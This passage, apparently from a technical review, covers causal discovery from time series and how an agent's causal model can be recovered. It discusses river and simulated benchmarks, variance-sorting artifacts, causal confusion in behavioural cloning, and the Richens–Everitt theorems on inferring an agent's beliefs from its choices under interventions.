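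Löwe and colleagues and Kougioulis and colleagues both assume that every causal effect takes at least one time step, so a loop between two variables takes at least two. This rules out the example of the car in its lane, where the loop takes one step because distance affects steering immediately and steering affects the next distance.

A pretrained network's output depends on the systems it was trained on as well as on the data. Kougioulis and colleagues say their network's output approximates the probability of each arrow given the data, under the training distribution. They warn that the network does not detect when its assumptions are broken, and that its predictions may then reflect biases in its training.

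Suppose that a fifth of all possible arrows in the training systems exist. Suppose also that the cause and effect are nearly uncorrelated for 5% of real arrows and 95% of absent ones. When the network finds almost no correlation, the probability of an arrow is

0.2 × 0.05 / (0.2 × 0.05 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 1.3%

Now let the recordings come from skilled controllers, whose corrections hide 90% of the real arrows in this way. The probability becomes

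0.2 × 0.9 / (0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.95) = 19%

This is almost the 20% one would guess without the data. A network trained only on random systems would still output 1.3%. If the agent's actions varied a little, the network could use other features of the recording, but an unwavering driver's recordings have no such features. Adding simulated controllers to the training set should teach a network to output greater uncertainty, but the network could not recover information that the recordings lack.

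During training, Kougioulis and colleagues give the network the correlations between variables at each lag and penalise it when its predictions conflict with the strong ones, which could make the problem worse. The added correlations and penalty raised the AUC from 0.868 to 0.926 on random systems, where a strong correlation usually indicates a causal link. In Kennaway's simulated controller, however, the only strong correlation was between the output and the disturbance, which have no direct link.

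### Rivers

Rivers are one of the few real systems with a known causal graph, since water at an upstream station later reaches the stations downstream. Stein, Shadaydeh and colleagues (2025), in *CausalRivers*, collected readings taken every 15 minutes from 2019 to 2023 at 666 stations in eastern Germany and 494 in Bavaria. They built the graphs from official records, remote sensing and Wikipedia, and checked every arrow by hand. Because causal discovery methods cannot handle hundreds of stations at once, they tested the methods on thousands of small subgraphs.

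They included some deliberately naive rules. One simply assumes that a smaller river flows into a larger one, and compares average discharge without looking at timing. A variant links each station only to the next larger one. The table gives average AUC on groups of five stations in eastern Germany:

| Method | Any connected group | Single chain | Common cause removed from the data |
|---|---|---|---|
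| Linear Granger method | 0.80 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Time-series LiNGAM | 0.75 | 0.77 | 0.70 |
| PCMCI | 0.65 | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| DYNOTEARS | 0.61 | 0.56 | 0.53 |
| Network pretrained on synthetic data | 0.65 | 0.68 | 0.56 |
| Smaller flows into larger | 0.75 | 0.70 | 0.66 |
| Smaller flows into next larger | 0.64 | 0.77 | 0.58 |

The linear Granger method was the most reliable, and a rule that ignores time beat PCMCI, DYNOTEARS and the pretrained network on two of the three kinds of group. These scores overstate how well the methods would do in practice, because the researchers report each method at its best settings, which can't be chosen without knowing the true graph. Rain that falls on several stations at once acts as a hidden confounder. The delay between stations also shrinks when the river runs faster, but most methods assume a fixed lag.

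The pretrained network, which dates from 2024, scored 0.883 on simulated brain scans in Kougioulis and colleagues' tests, but this success did not carry over to rivers. Training it further on Bavarian rivers, with their true graphs, improved its scores on every kind of group in eastern Germany, and it then beat the best other method on half of them. True graphs from a similar system can therefore help a lot, but for the behaviour of agents they are scarce outside simulators.

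### Simulated benchmarks

*TimeGraph* (Ferdous, Hossain and Gani, 2025) provides 18 kinds of simulated time series, half of which contain a hidden confounder. They include linear and nonlinear relationships, trends, seasonal patterns, irregular sampling and missing values. The researchers tested four algorithms on ten datasets, each with four variables and 500 time steps. The true graph apparently has nine arrows, so an algorithm that returns an empty graph makes nine errors.

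On linear data with Gaussian noise, PCMCI+ recovered the graph perfectly. On nonlinear data, with squared and cubed terms, it made 10 errors with Gaussian noise and 45 with heavy-tailed noise. With trends and seasonal patterns, it made 26 errors. LPCMCI, a related method that allows for hidden confounders, made three errors on linear Gaussian data with a confounder, where PCMCI+ made nine. These are small demonstrations, and some results look due to chance. For example, PCMCI+ made fewer errors on the nonlinear Gaussian data after the researchers added a confounder.

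The toolkit in *Composable Causality*, published in November 2026, lets researchers change one property of the data at a time. Its benchmark runs eight discovery methods on nine graphs of four to eight variables, each under nine conditions, with ten noise samples for each combination. On linear data, DYNOTEARS found essentially every arrow, with an F1 of 0.99. PCMCI with partial correlations found 65% of the arrows, and a Granger test had an F1 of about 0.43. Six of the eight methods could not run when values were missing. The toolkit also tests estimates of treatment effects, but it assigns treatments at random, so this benchmark does not cover policies that react to the state either.

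### When variance gives the answer away

DYNOTEARS scored 0.99 here and close to chance on rivers, partly because of how researchers simulate data. If each variable is the sum of its causes and fresh noise of the same size, variance accumulates along the causal order. In a chain X → Y → Z with coefficients of 1 and noise of variance 1, the variances are 1, 2 and 3. Sorting the variables by variance would then recover the order without any causal reasoning.

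Methods that minimise squared error do this implicitly, which is why switching from metres to centimetres reversed the arrow in the NOTEARS example. If r is the correlation between X and Y, the total error of X → Y minus that of Y → X is r²(Var(X) − Var(Y)). These methods therefore always point the arrow from the less variable quantity to the more variable one, whichever is the cause.

Reisach and colleagues drew attention to this in 2021 and proposed a measure, varsortability, which is the share of causal paths that run from lower to higher variance. A value of 0.5 gives no clue and 1 gives the whole order. For same-step arrows in the toolkit's benchmark, it averaged 0.93. *Composable Causality* therefore adds two baselines. One sorts the variables by variance and regresses each on those before it, and the other does the same in random order. These are the F1 scores before and after rescaling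 every variable to the same variance:

| Method | Original data | Rescaled data |
|---|---|---|
| DYNOTEARS | 0.99 | 0.82 |
| Sort by variance, then regress | 0.93 | 0.81 |
| Random order, then regress | 0.79 | 0.79 |

Rescaling cut DYNOTEARS's lead over the best competing method from 0.23 to 0.05. It did not affect PCMCI with partial correlations, time-series LiNGAM or the Granger test, whose results do not depend on units.

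Even a random order does well because time determines the direction of arrows between steps, and only one to three arrows in each graph run within a step. This flaw therefore doesn't affect a trajectory whose arrows all run forward in time.

When causal effects within a time step do matter, a skilled agent can make effects vary less than their causes. In Kennaway's cruise control example, wind and hills affect the car's speed, but their standard deviation is 23 times that of the speed. A method that assumes variance increases from cause to effect would wrongly conclude that the car's speed causes the wind.

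## Recovering what drives an agent's choices

Most of the methods so far look for the environment's graph. But copying an agent, or predicting what it would do in a new situation, requires knowing which inputs cause its actions and what it believes those actions will do.

### Imitators that copy the wrong cause

The simplest way to copy an agent is behavioural cloning, in which a network learns to predict an expert's recorded action from what the expert saw. One example is a network that brakes whenever the dashboard's brake light is on. De Haan and colleagues call this mistake causal misidentification, or causal confusion, in which the clone responds to something that accompanies the expert's actions without causing them.

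Time order does not reveal the mistake. The light comes on only after the driver brakes, but braking lasts for many camera frames, and in most of them the light is already on when the driver decides to keep braking. What the driver saw and did a moment earlier affects both the current light and the driver's current choice, which makes a fork. Every recording of that driver contains this fork, so testing on held-out recordings does not reveal the mistake either. The correlation breaks only when the clone drives, because its own braking then controls the light, and a clone that waits for the light before it brakes will never brake.

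Suppose a car waits 20 seconds at each red light, drives for 20 seconds to the next one, and records ten frames a second. A policy that repeats the previous action is wrong in two frames out of every 400, so it predicts the driver's actions with 99.5% accuracy. If the policy controlled the car, it would keep repeating its first action, so the car would either never move or never stop.

Giving the clone more information can therefore make it worse. De Haan and colleagues tested this on MountainCar (a car that has to rock its way out of a valley), Hopper (a simulated one-legged robot) and the Atari games Pong, Enduro and UpNDown. For each task they trained two networks of the same design on the same demonstrations, but gave one of them the expert's previous action as well, either as an extra number in the state or as a digit printed on the screen. Both learned to predict held-out expert actions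 almost perfectly. The network without the previous action approached the expert's rewards as the number of demonstrations grew, while the other needed many more demonstrations or failed altogether. In Pong, the network with the previous action predicted the expert's actions more accurately but received less reward.

The tasks were rigged, since the researchers added the misleading input themselves. But they also point to an earlier experiment by another team, who trained policies to drive in the video game Grand Theft Auto V with and without a record of the car's past positions:

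| Measure | With past positions | Without |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity on held-out recordings (lower is better) | 0.834 | 0.989 |
| Distance driven | 144.92 | 268.95 |
| Interventions | 2.94 | 1.30 |
| Collisions | 6.49 | 3.38 |

A car's past positions are useful to a driver, but they also reveal the driver's recent actions. This misleading clue occurs naturally in the data.

### Choosing a graph by trial or by asking

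Each of the n variables the clone observes either has an arrow into the expert's action or does not, so there are 2ⁿ possible graphs. De Haan and colleagues train a single network for all of them. As in Ke and colleagues' method, the network receives only the inputs that a randomly drawn graph allows, but here it also receives a list of those inputs. The trained network can act as the clone for any graph, including one that uses the road and ignores the light.

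The recordings cannot be trusted to choose among these clones, so the researchers choose by intervening, in one of two ways.

In the first, clones act in the environment and the learner records only the total reward of each run. It then fits a linear regression that gives each variable i a weight w_i, which estimates how much including the variable raises the reward. The probability that the variable belongs in the graph is σ(w_i/τ), where τ is a constant, so w_i/τ serves as γ. The learner samples the next graph to try from these probabilities.

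Say there are two variables, the pedestrian ahead and the brake light, and the clones earn these rewards:

| Clone uses | Reward |
|---|---|
| Pedestrian only | 10 |
| Pedestrian and light | 2 |
| Light only | 1 |
| Neither | 0 |

Including the pedestrian raises the average reward from 0.5 to 6, which gives it a weight of 5.5. Including the light lowers the average reward from 5 to 1.5, which gives it a weight of −3.5. With τ = 1, the probabilities of including them are 0.996 and 0.03, so the learner keeps only the pedestrian.

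The other way is to let a mixture of the clones act, pick out the states where clones with different graphs disagree most, and ask the expert what to do there. The learner then chooses the graph whose clone agrees best with the expert's answers. DAgger, the standard method for imitation with a live expert, also asks for labels, but it needs many more because it uses them to retrain the policy on every kind of state it meets.

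After tens of runs on MountainCar and Hopper, learning from rewards found the correct graph and scored close to a clone that had never seen the previous action. A rival method that trains the imitator to produce trajectories indistinguishable from the expert's needed about 1,500 runs on Hopper. Asking the expert also found the correct graph in both tasks with few questions, while DAgger needed hundreds of questions to do as well on MountainCar and tens of thousands on Hopper. On the Atari games, learning from rewards improved the clone in all three and closed the gap in Pong and UpNDown, but asking the expert did not work. De Haan and colleagues suggest that agreement with the expert is an imperfect guide to the reward.

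That failure matters more than the success to someone who wants to understand the expert, because trial by reward finds the inputs that a good policy needs. If a driver slows down at a certain church out of habit, the church is a real cause of the driver's actions, but a learner that selects for reward will leave it out. Only the questions test what drives the expert's choices.

Both methods also need variables to choose among. For the Atari games, the researchers compressed each image into 30 or 50 numbers, and even 30 numbers allow more than a billion graphs. When they rotated MountainCar's state so that every number mixed causes with the misleading input, the reward fell from −137 to −145 for trials and from −140 to −165 for questions. They could not use the PC algorithm instead, because it relies on faithfulness, which they say fails here.

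### Later fixes

Later methods address the problem in particular cases. *Fighting Copycat Agents in Behavioral Cloning from Observation Histories* (2020) deals with clones that see several past observations and learn to repeat the previous action. Because the misleading variable is known in advance, the method doesn't need to search over graphs, and it works from recordings alone. Pfrommer, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Initial State Interventions for Deconfounded Imitation Learning*, use the fact that an experimenter can usually choose the state in which a run begins. Their algorithm relies on this choice to decide which variables to hide from the clone, without rewards or further questions to the expert. They prove that, under certain assumptions, it never hides a variable the expert responds to, though it may keep some the expert ignores. They tested it on two simple control tasks, CartPole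 and a simulated reaching arm.

Guo, Dong and colleagues (2026), in *Deploying Embodied Model with Online Residual Imitation*, review this work and call the problem a standing hazard of imitation learning, because nobody has shown that a fix for one instance transfers to another. They also mention that some researchers instead blame covariate shift, meaning that the clone's own actions take it to states the expert seldom visited. The two explanations overlap, since the brake light misleads the clone only after such a shift. The general remedy is the same for both, which is to keep asking the expert during deployment, but this is expensive.

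In their own example, a large pretrained model controls a robot arm, and a human operator takes over when it goes wrong. A small network, the residual head, learns from these takeovers to correct the model. Its training target is the operator's action minus the model's. Giving the head the model's action as an input, which seems a natural choice, lets it copy part of the target. Suppose the model's action is 5 mm to the right and the operator's is 2 mm, so the target is 2 − 5 = −3. The head can produce the −5 by flipping the sign of its input, which leaves it to learn the 2, the operator's whole action, from the camera images. When the robot adds the correction to the model's action, the −5 cancels the model's 5, leaving only the head's estimate of the operator's action.

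Guo and colleagues prove that if a correction head sees the large model's action, the best such head always yields the same final action as a policy cloned from scratch on the operator's takeovers, whatever the data and the loss. The large model then contributes nothing, so they withhold its action from the head. On a real socket-insertion task, this kind of correction raised the success rate from 10.0% to 53.3% with two hours of human data.

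The proof does not fully explain why the cure works, because it covers heads that can compute any function of their inputs. If the model is deterministic, its action is a function of the images and the robot's state, so such a head could compute the action and cancel it without being given it. The cure must work because it is much easier for a small head to copy an action than to reproduce the large model that computes it.

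### Reading beliefs from choices

Explaining why an agent responds to certain inputs, beyond identifying which ones, requires knowing the causal model it relies on. A passive log contains very little information about that model.

Suppose carrying an umbrella is worth 0.7 to an agent whatever the weather, while not carrying one is worth 1 on a dry day and 0 on a wet day. The expected value of not carrying one is then one minus the chance of rain, so the agent should carry the umbrella when that chance exceeds 0.3. If the agent never carries one in the log, the investigator learns that the agent puts the chance of rain below 0.3. A longer log of the same behaviour does not narrow this range.

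Now suppose someone can force rain with probability q, with a sprinkler over the agent's street, and tells the agent what q is. If the natural chance of rain is p, the chance of getting wet is q + (1 − q)p. The investigator raises q from zero and watches for the point at which the agent picks up the umbrella. If the choice flips at q = 0.125, then

0.125 + 0.875p = 0.3

and p = 0.2. For an agent that already carries an umbrella, the investigator would instead force dry days with probability q, using a canopy, and solve (1 − q)p = 0.3.

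The same trick reveals arrows. Add two variables, the air pressure and the needle of a barometer, and suppose the agent sees neither unless told. The investigator fixes one of them, tells the agent so, and looks for the switch again:

| What the investigator fixes | Choice flips at | Implied chance of rain |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | rain forced with q = 0.125 | 0.2 |
| Low pressure | dry forced with q = 0.5 | 0.6 |
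| High pressure | rain forced with q = 0.222 | 0.1 |
| Needle, at either end of the dial | rain forced with q = 0.125 | 0.2 |

The agent's model therefore has an arrow from pressure to rain and none from the needle to rain. It also implies that the pressure is low with probability r = 0.2, the only solution of 0.6r + 0.1(1 − r) = 0.2. The investigator has learned all this from one yes-or-no choice about an umbrella. Nobody can keep the air pressure over a town low, but if the agent is a program, the investigator can tell it that somebody has.

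### The theorem of Richens and Everitt

Richens and Everitt proved that the trick works in general. They assume that:

- the agent makes a single decision, and the investigator knows the utility function that scores it;
- the decision does not change any of the environment variables that affect the utility;
- no one decision is best in every state of the environment;
- the environment variables include all their common causes, and each takes finitely many values;
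- the agent chooses well under every local intervention, and under every random mixture of them, when told which one is in force.

A local intervention changes a variable by a rule that doesn't depend on any other variable, such as setting it to a constant or flipping it. Hiding some of the agent's inputs is also a local intervention.

If the agent's choices are optimal, they are enough to recover the exact causal graph and all the probabilities for every variable upstream of the utility. The proof starts with the variables that directly affect the utility and works backwards, as the example went from rain to pressure. *summary of robust agents learn causal world model*, a post on the Alignment Forum, presents the intuition as an induction, in which an agent that controls the utility under any disturbance must know how the utility's causes affect it, then how their causes affect them, and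 so on.

The result holds for "almost all" environments, and the exceptions require finely tuned parameter values. For example, if a variable X changes only how widely an outcome varies, and the utility depends only on the outcome's average, then interventions on X never change the best decision, so the arrow from X can't be detected from the agent's choices.

An agent that is only nearly optimal has a regret δ, the most utility it ever loses compared with the best policy. Richens and Everitt prove that the model recovered from such an agent is approximate, with an error that grows in proportion to δ when δ is small. Weak arrows may be missing. In the umbrella case, an agent with δ = 0.01 may switch its decision at any chance of getting wet between 29% and 31%, so the investigator's estimate of p will fall between 0.19 and 0.21. With δ = 0.05, the estimate will fall between 0.14 and 0.25.

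They also prove the converse, that a good enough causal model is sufficient for choosing well under these changes. Together, the two results imply that an agent cannot reliably adapt to every such change unless its training data and built-in assumptions determine the causal model. If all its data are passive recordings that fit several graphs equally well, there is some intervention under which it may choose badly, however large its network or long its training.

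The second assumption rules out tasks like driving. Richens and Everitt expected that it mainly simplified the proof. Ceriscioli and Mohan have since proved a version of the result for agents whose actions change their environment, in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation* (2025).

### Agents that pursue many goals

A year after the first theorem, Richens and colleagues proved a companion result in "General agents contain world models", where the environment stays the same and the goals change. The environment has finitely many states, all visible to the agent, and the agent can get from any state to any other. A goal is a sequence of sub-goals, such as "go to the kitchen, then turn on the dishwasher", or a choice between several sequences. A goal's depth is the number of sub-goals in its longest sequence. On every goal of depth up to n, the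 agent's success rate must be at least 1 − δ times the best possible.

The investigator gives the agent a goal with two incompatible branches and sees which it picks. Suppose a button opens a door with probability 0.3, and the door closes by itself. The agent has to press the button ten times, and its first action commits it to the door opening either at most r times or more than r times. The chance of at most two openings is 38%, so with r = 2 a good agent chooses "more than two". The chance of at most three is 65%, so with r = 3 it chooses "at most three". From this switch alone, the investigator can infer that the probability lies between about 0.26 and 0.35, without pressing the button.

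If P is the true probability of reaching state s′ after action a in state s, and P̂ is the investigator's estimate, they prove that

|P̂ − P| ≤ √( 2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ)) )

For P = 0.2, δ = 0.1 and n = 101, the error is at most 0.06. The same bound holds for an agent that fails far more often, with δ = 0.9, if it keeps to that failure rate at n = 901. The bound is less informative for rare events. For P = 0.001 and the first agent, it is 0.005, several times the probability, so the agent may know almost nothing about such events. If the agent's goals depend only on the very next state, its choices reveal nothing about the probabilities, even if they are optimal.

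The test used a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. The agent learned from trajectories of a random policy, and longer trajectories made it competent at deeper goals. It always failed completely at some goals, which makes the bound above useless. The recovered probabilities were still accurate on average, and their mean error shrank roughly as 1/√n. This is encouraging, but the environment was very small, and the random policy gave the agent varied data that recordings of a skilled agent lack.

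The recovered model contains less causal information than the one from the 2024 theorem. It gives the effect of each action in each state, and so the arrows from one step to the next if variables affect each other only across steps. It does not give the arrows within a step. If X and Y change within the same step, almost any set of transition probabilities fits both X → Y and Y → X, and an agent can pursue every goal perfectly without knowing which is right. It would need to know the direction if someone intervened on X. Adapting to a new environment therefore requires more causal knowledge than pursuing a new goal in the old one.

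### How much the assumptions can give way

Both theorems require the investigator to know what the agent wants. In the umbrella example, a flip at q = 0.125 would imply a 9% chance of rain if carrying were worth 0.8 instead of 0.7, and a 43% chance if it were worth 0.5. Lionel Levine notes in *Math for AI Safety* (2026) that the same behaviour fits many combinations of model and goal, so nobody can recover both from behaviour alone without further assumptions.

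Interventions sometimes help here too. If the investigator controls the weather completely, forcing rain with probability α and dry days otherwise, the agent's belief about natural rain no longer matters. The agent's choice will flip at α = 0.3, which reveals its threshold. This works because the investigator knows that the agent cares about rain. When the investigator supplies the agent's goals, the problem arises only if the agent is pursuing something else.

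Near-optimal behaviour is less essential than it first appeared. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (Cifuentes, 2026) extends the 2025 result to agents that choose partly at random, provided that δ is below one half. This limit is needed because an agent that tosses a coin between the two branches succeeds half the time whatever the probabilities are. No agent can succeed more than 100% of the time, so the coin-tossing agent satisfies δ = 1/2 without knowing anything about the environment. The paper also shows that a much smaller set of goals is enough, and covers environments that the agent sees only in part.

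Nayebi (2026), in *What Capable Agents Must Know*, replaces the worst-case requirement with an average over the test goals, which comes closer to what anyone can measure. One version of his bound on the average error is

1.73/√n + 1.5δ̄

plus a term that shrinks as 1/n, where δ̄ is the average regret. Deeper goals shrink the first term but not the second. With an average regret of 0.04, the guarantee never gets better than 0.06. His result also treats the recovered probabilities as effects of actions only where choosing an action amounts to an intervention, which hidden reasons for acting would prevent. And he points out that no theorem of this kind can force an agent to know things its goals never test.

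The requirement for responses to many interventions is harder to relax, and recorded trajectories don't meet it because a log shows what the agent did under one goal in one environment. Richens and Everitt expect that an agent robust to fewer changes would still reveal part of the causal model, but recovering even that part requires some changes. If the agent is a program, an investigator can give it hypothetical goals and record its first action for each. A person or a firm will not answer thousands of such questions. Even for a program, Levine lists as an open problem how many queries the 2024 method needs when each one returns a single sampled action instead of exact probabilities.

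Another worry is that the theorem is circular, since an agent that chooses well under every intervention seems to have a causal model by definition. Richens and colleagues raise a version of this worry about research that looks for world models inside neural networks. In one such study, researchers altered a game-playing network's internal record of the board and found that its moves changed to match. Richens and colleagues argue that requiring sensible behaviour after such tampering comes close to assuming a causal model at the start. They defend their own approach on the grounds that it assumes only competence, which researchers can measure.

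That defence is logically sound, but measuring regret means comparing the agent with the best possible policy, and finding that policy under an untried intervention requires a causal model of the environment. The theorems are therefore a poor tool for learning about an environment that the investigator does not already understand, unless there is independent evidence that the agent performs well.

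The difficulty disappears if the aim is to learn what the agent believes. Richens and colleagues point out that their proof still works if the agent is nearly optimal according to its own model instead of the true one. The algorithm then returns the agent's model, whether or not that model is correct. If the umbrella agent flips at q = 0.125 in a town where it rains every other day, the algorithm still returns 0.2, which is the agent's false belief about the chance of rain. Similarly, the firm that credits its December advertising with the holiday sales would reveal the mistaken arrow in its causal graph by how it changed its spending when told that sales would be fixed regardless.

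The two theorems show that anyone with access to the agent's full set of responses could extract the information in such a model. Neither shows that the agent uses the model, or where in a network it might be.
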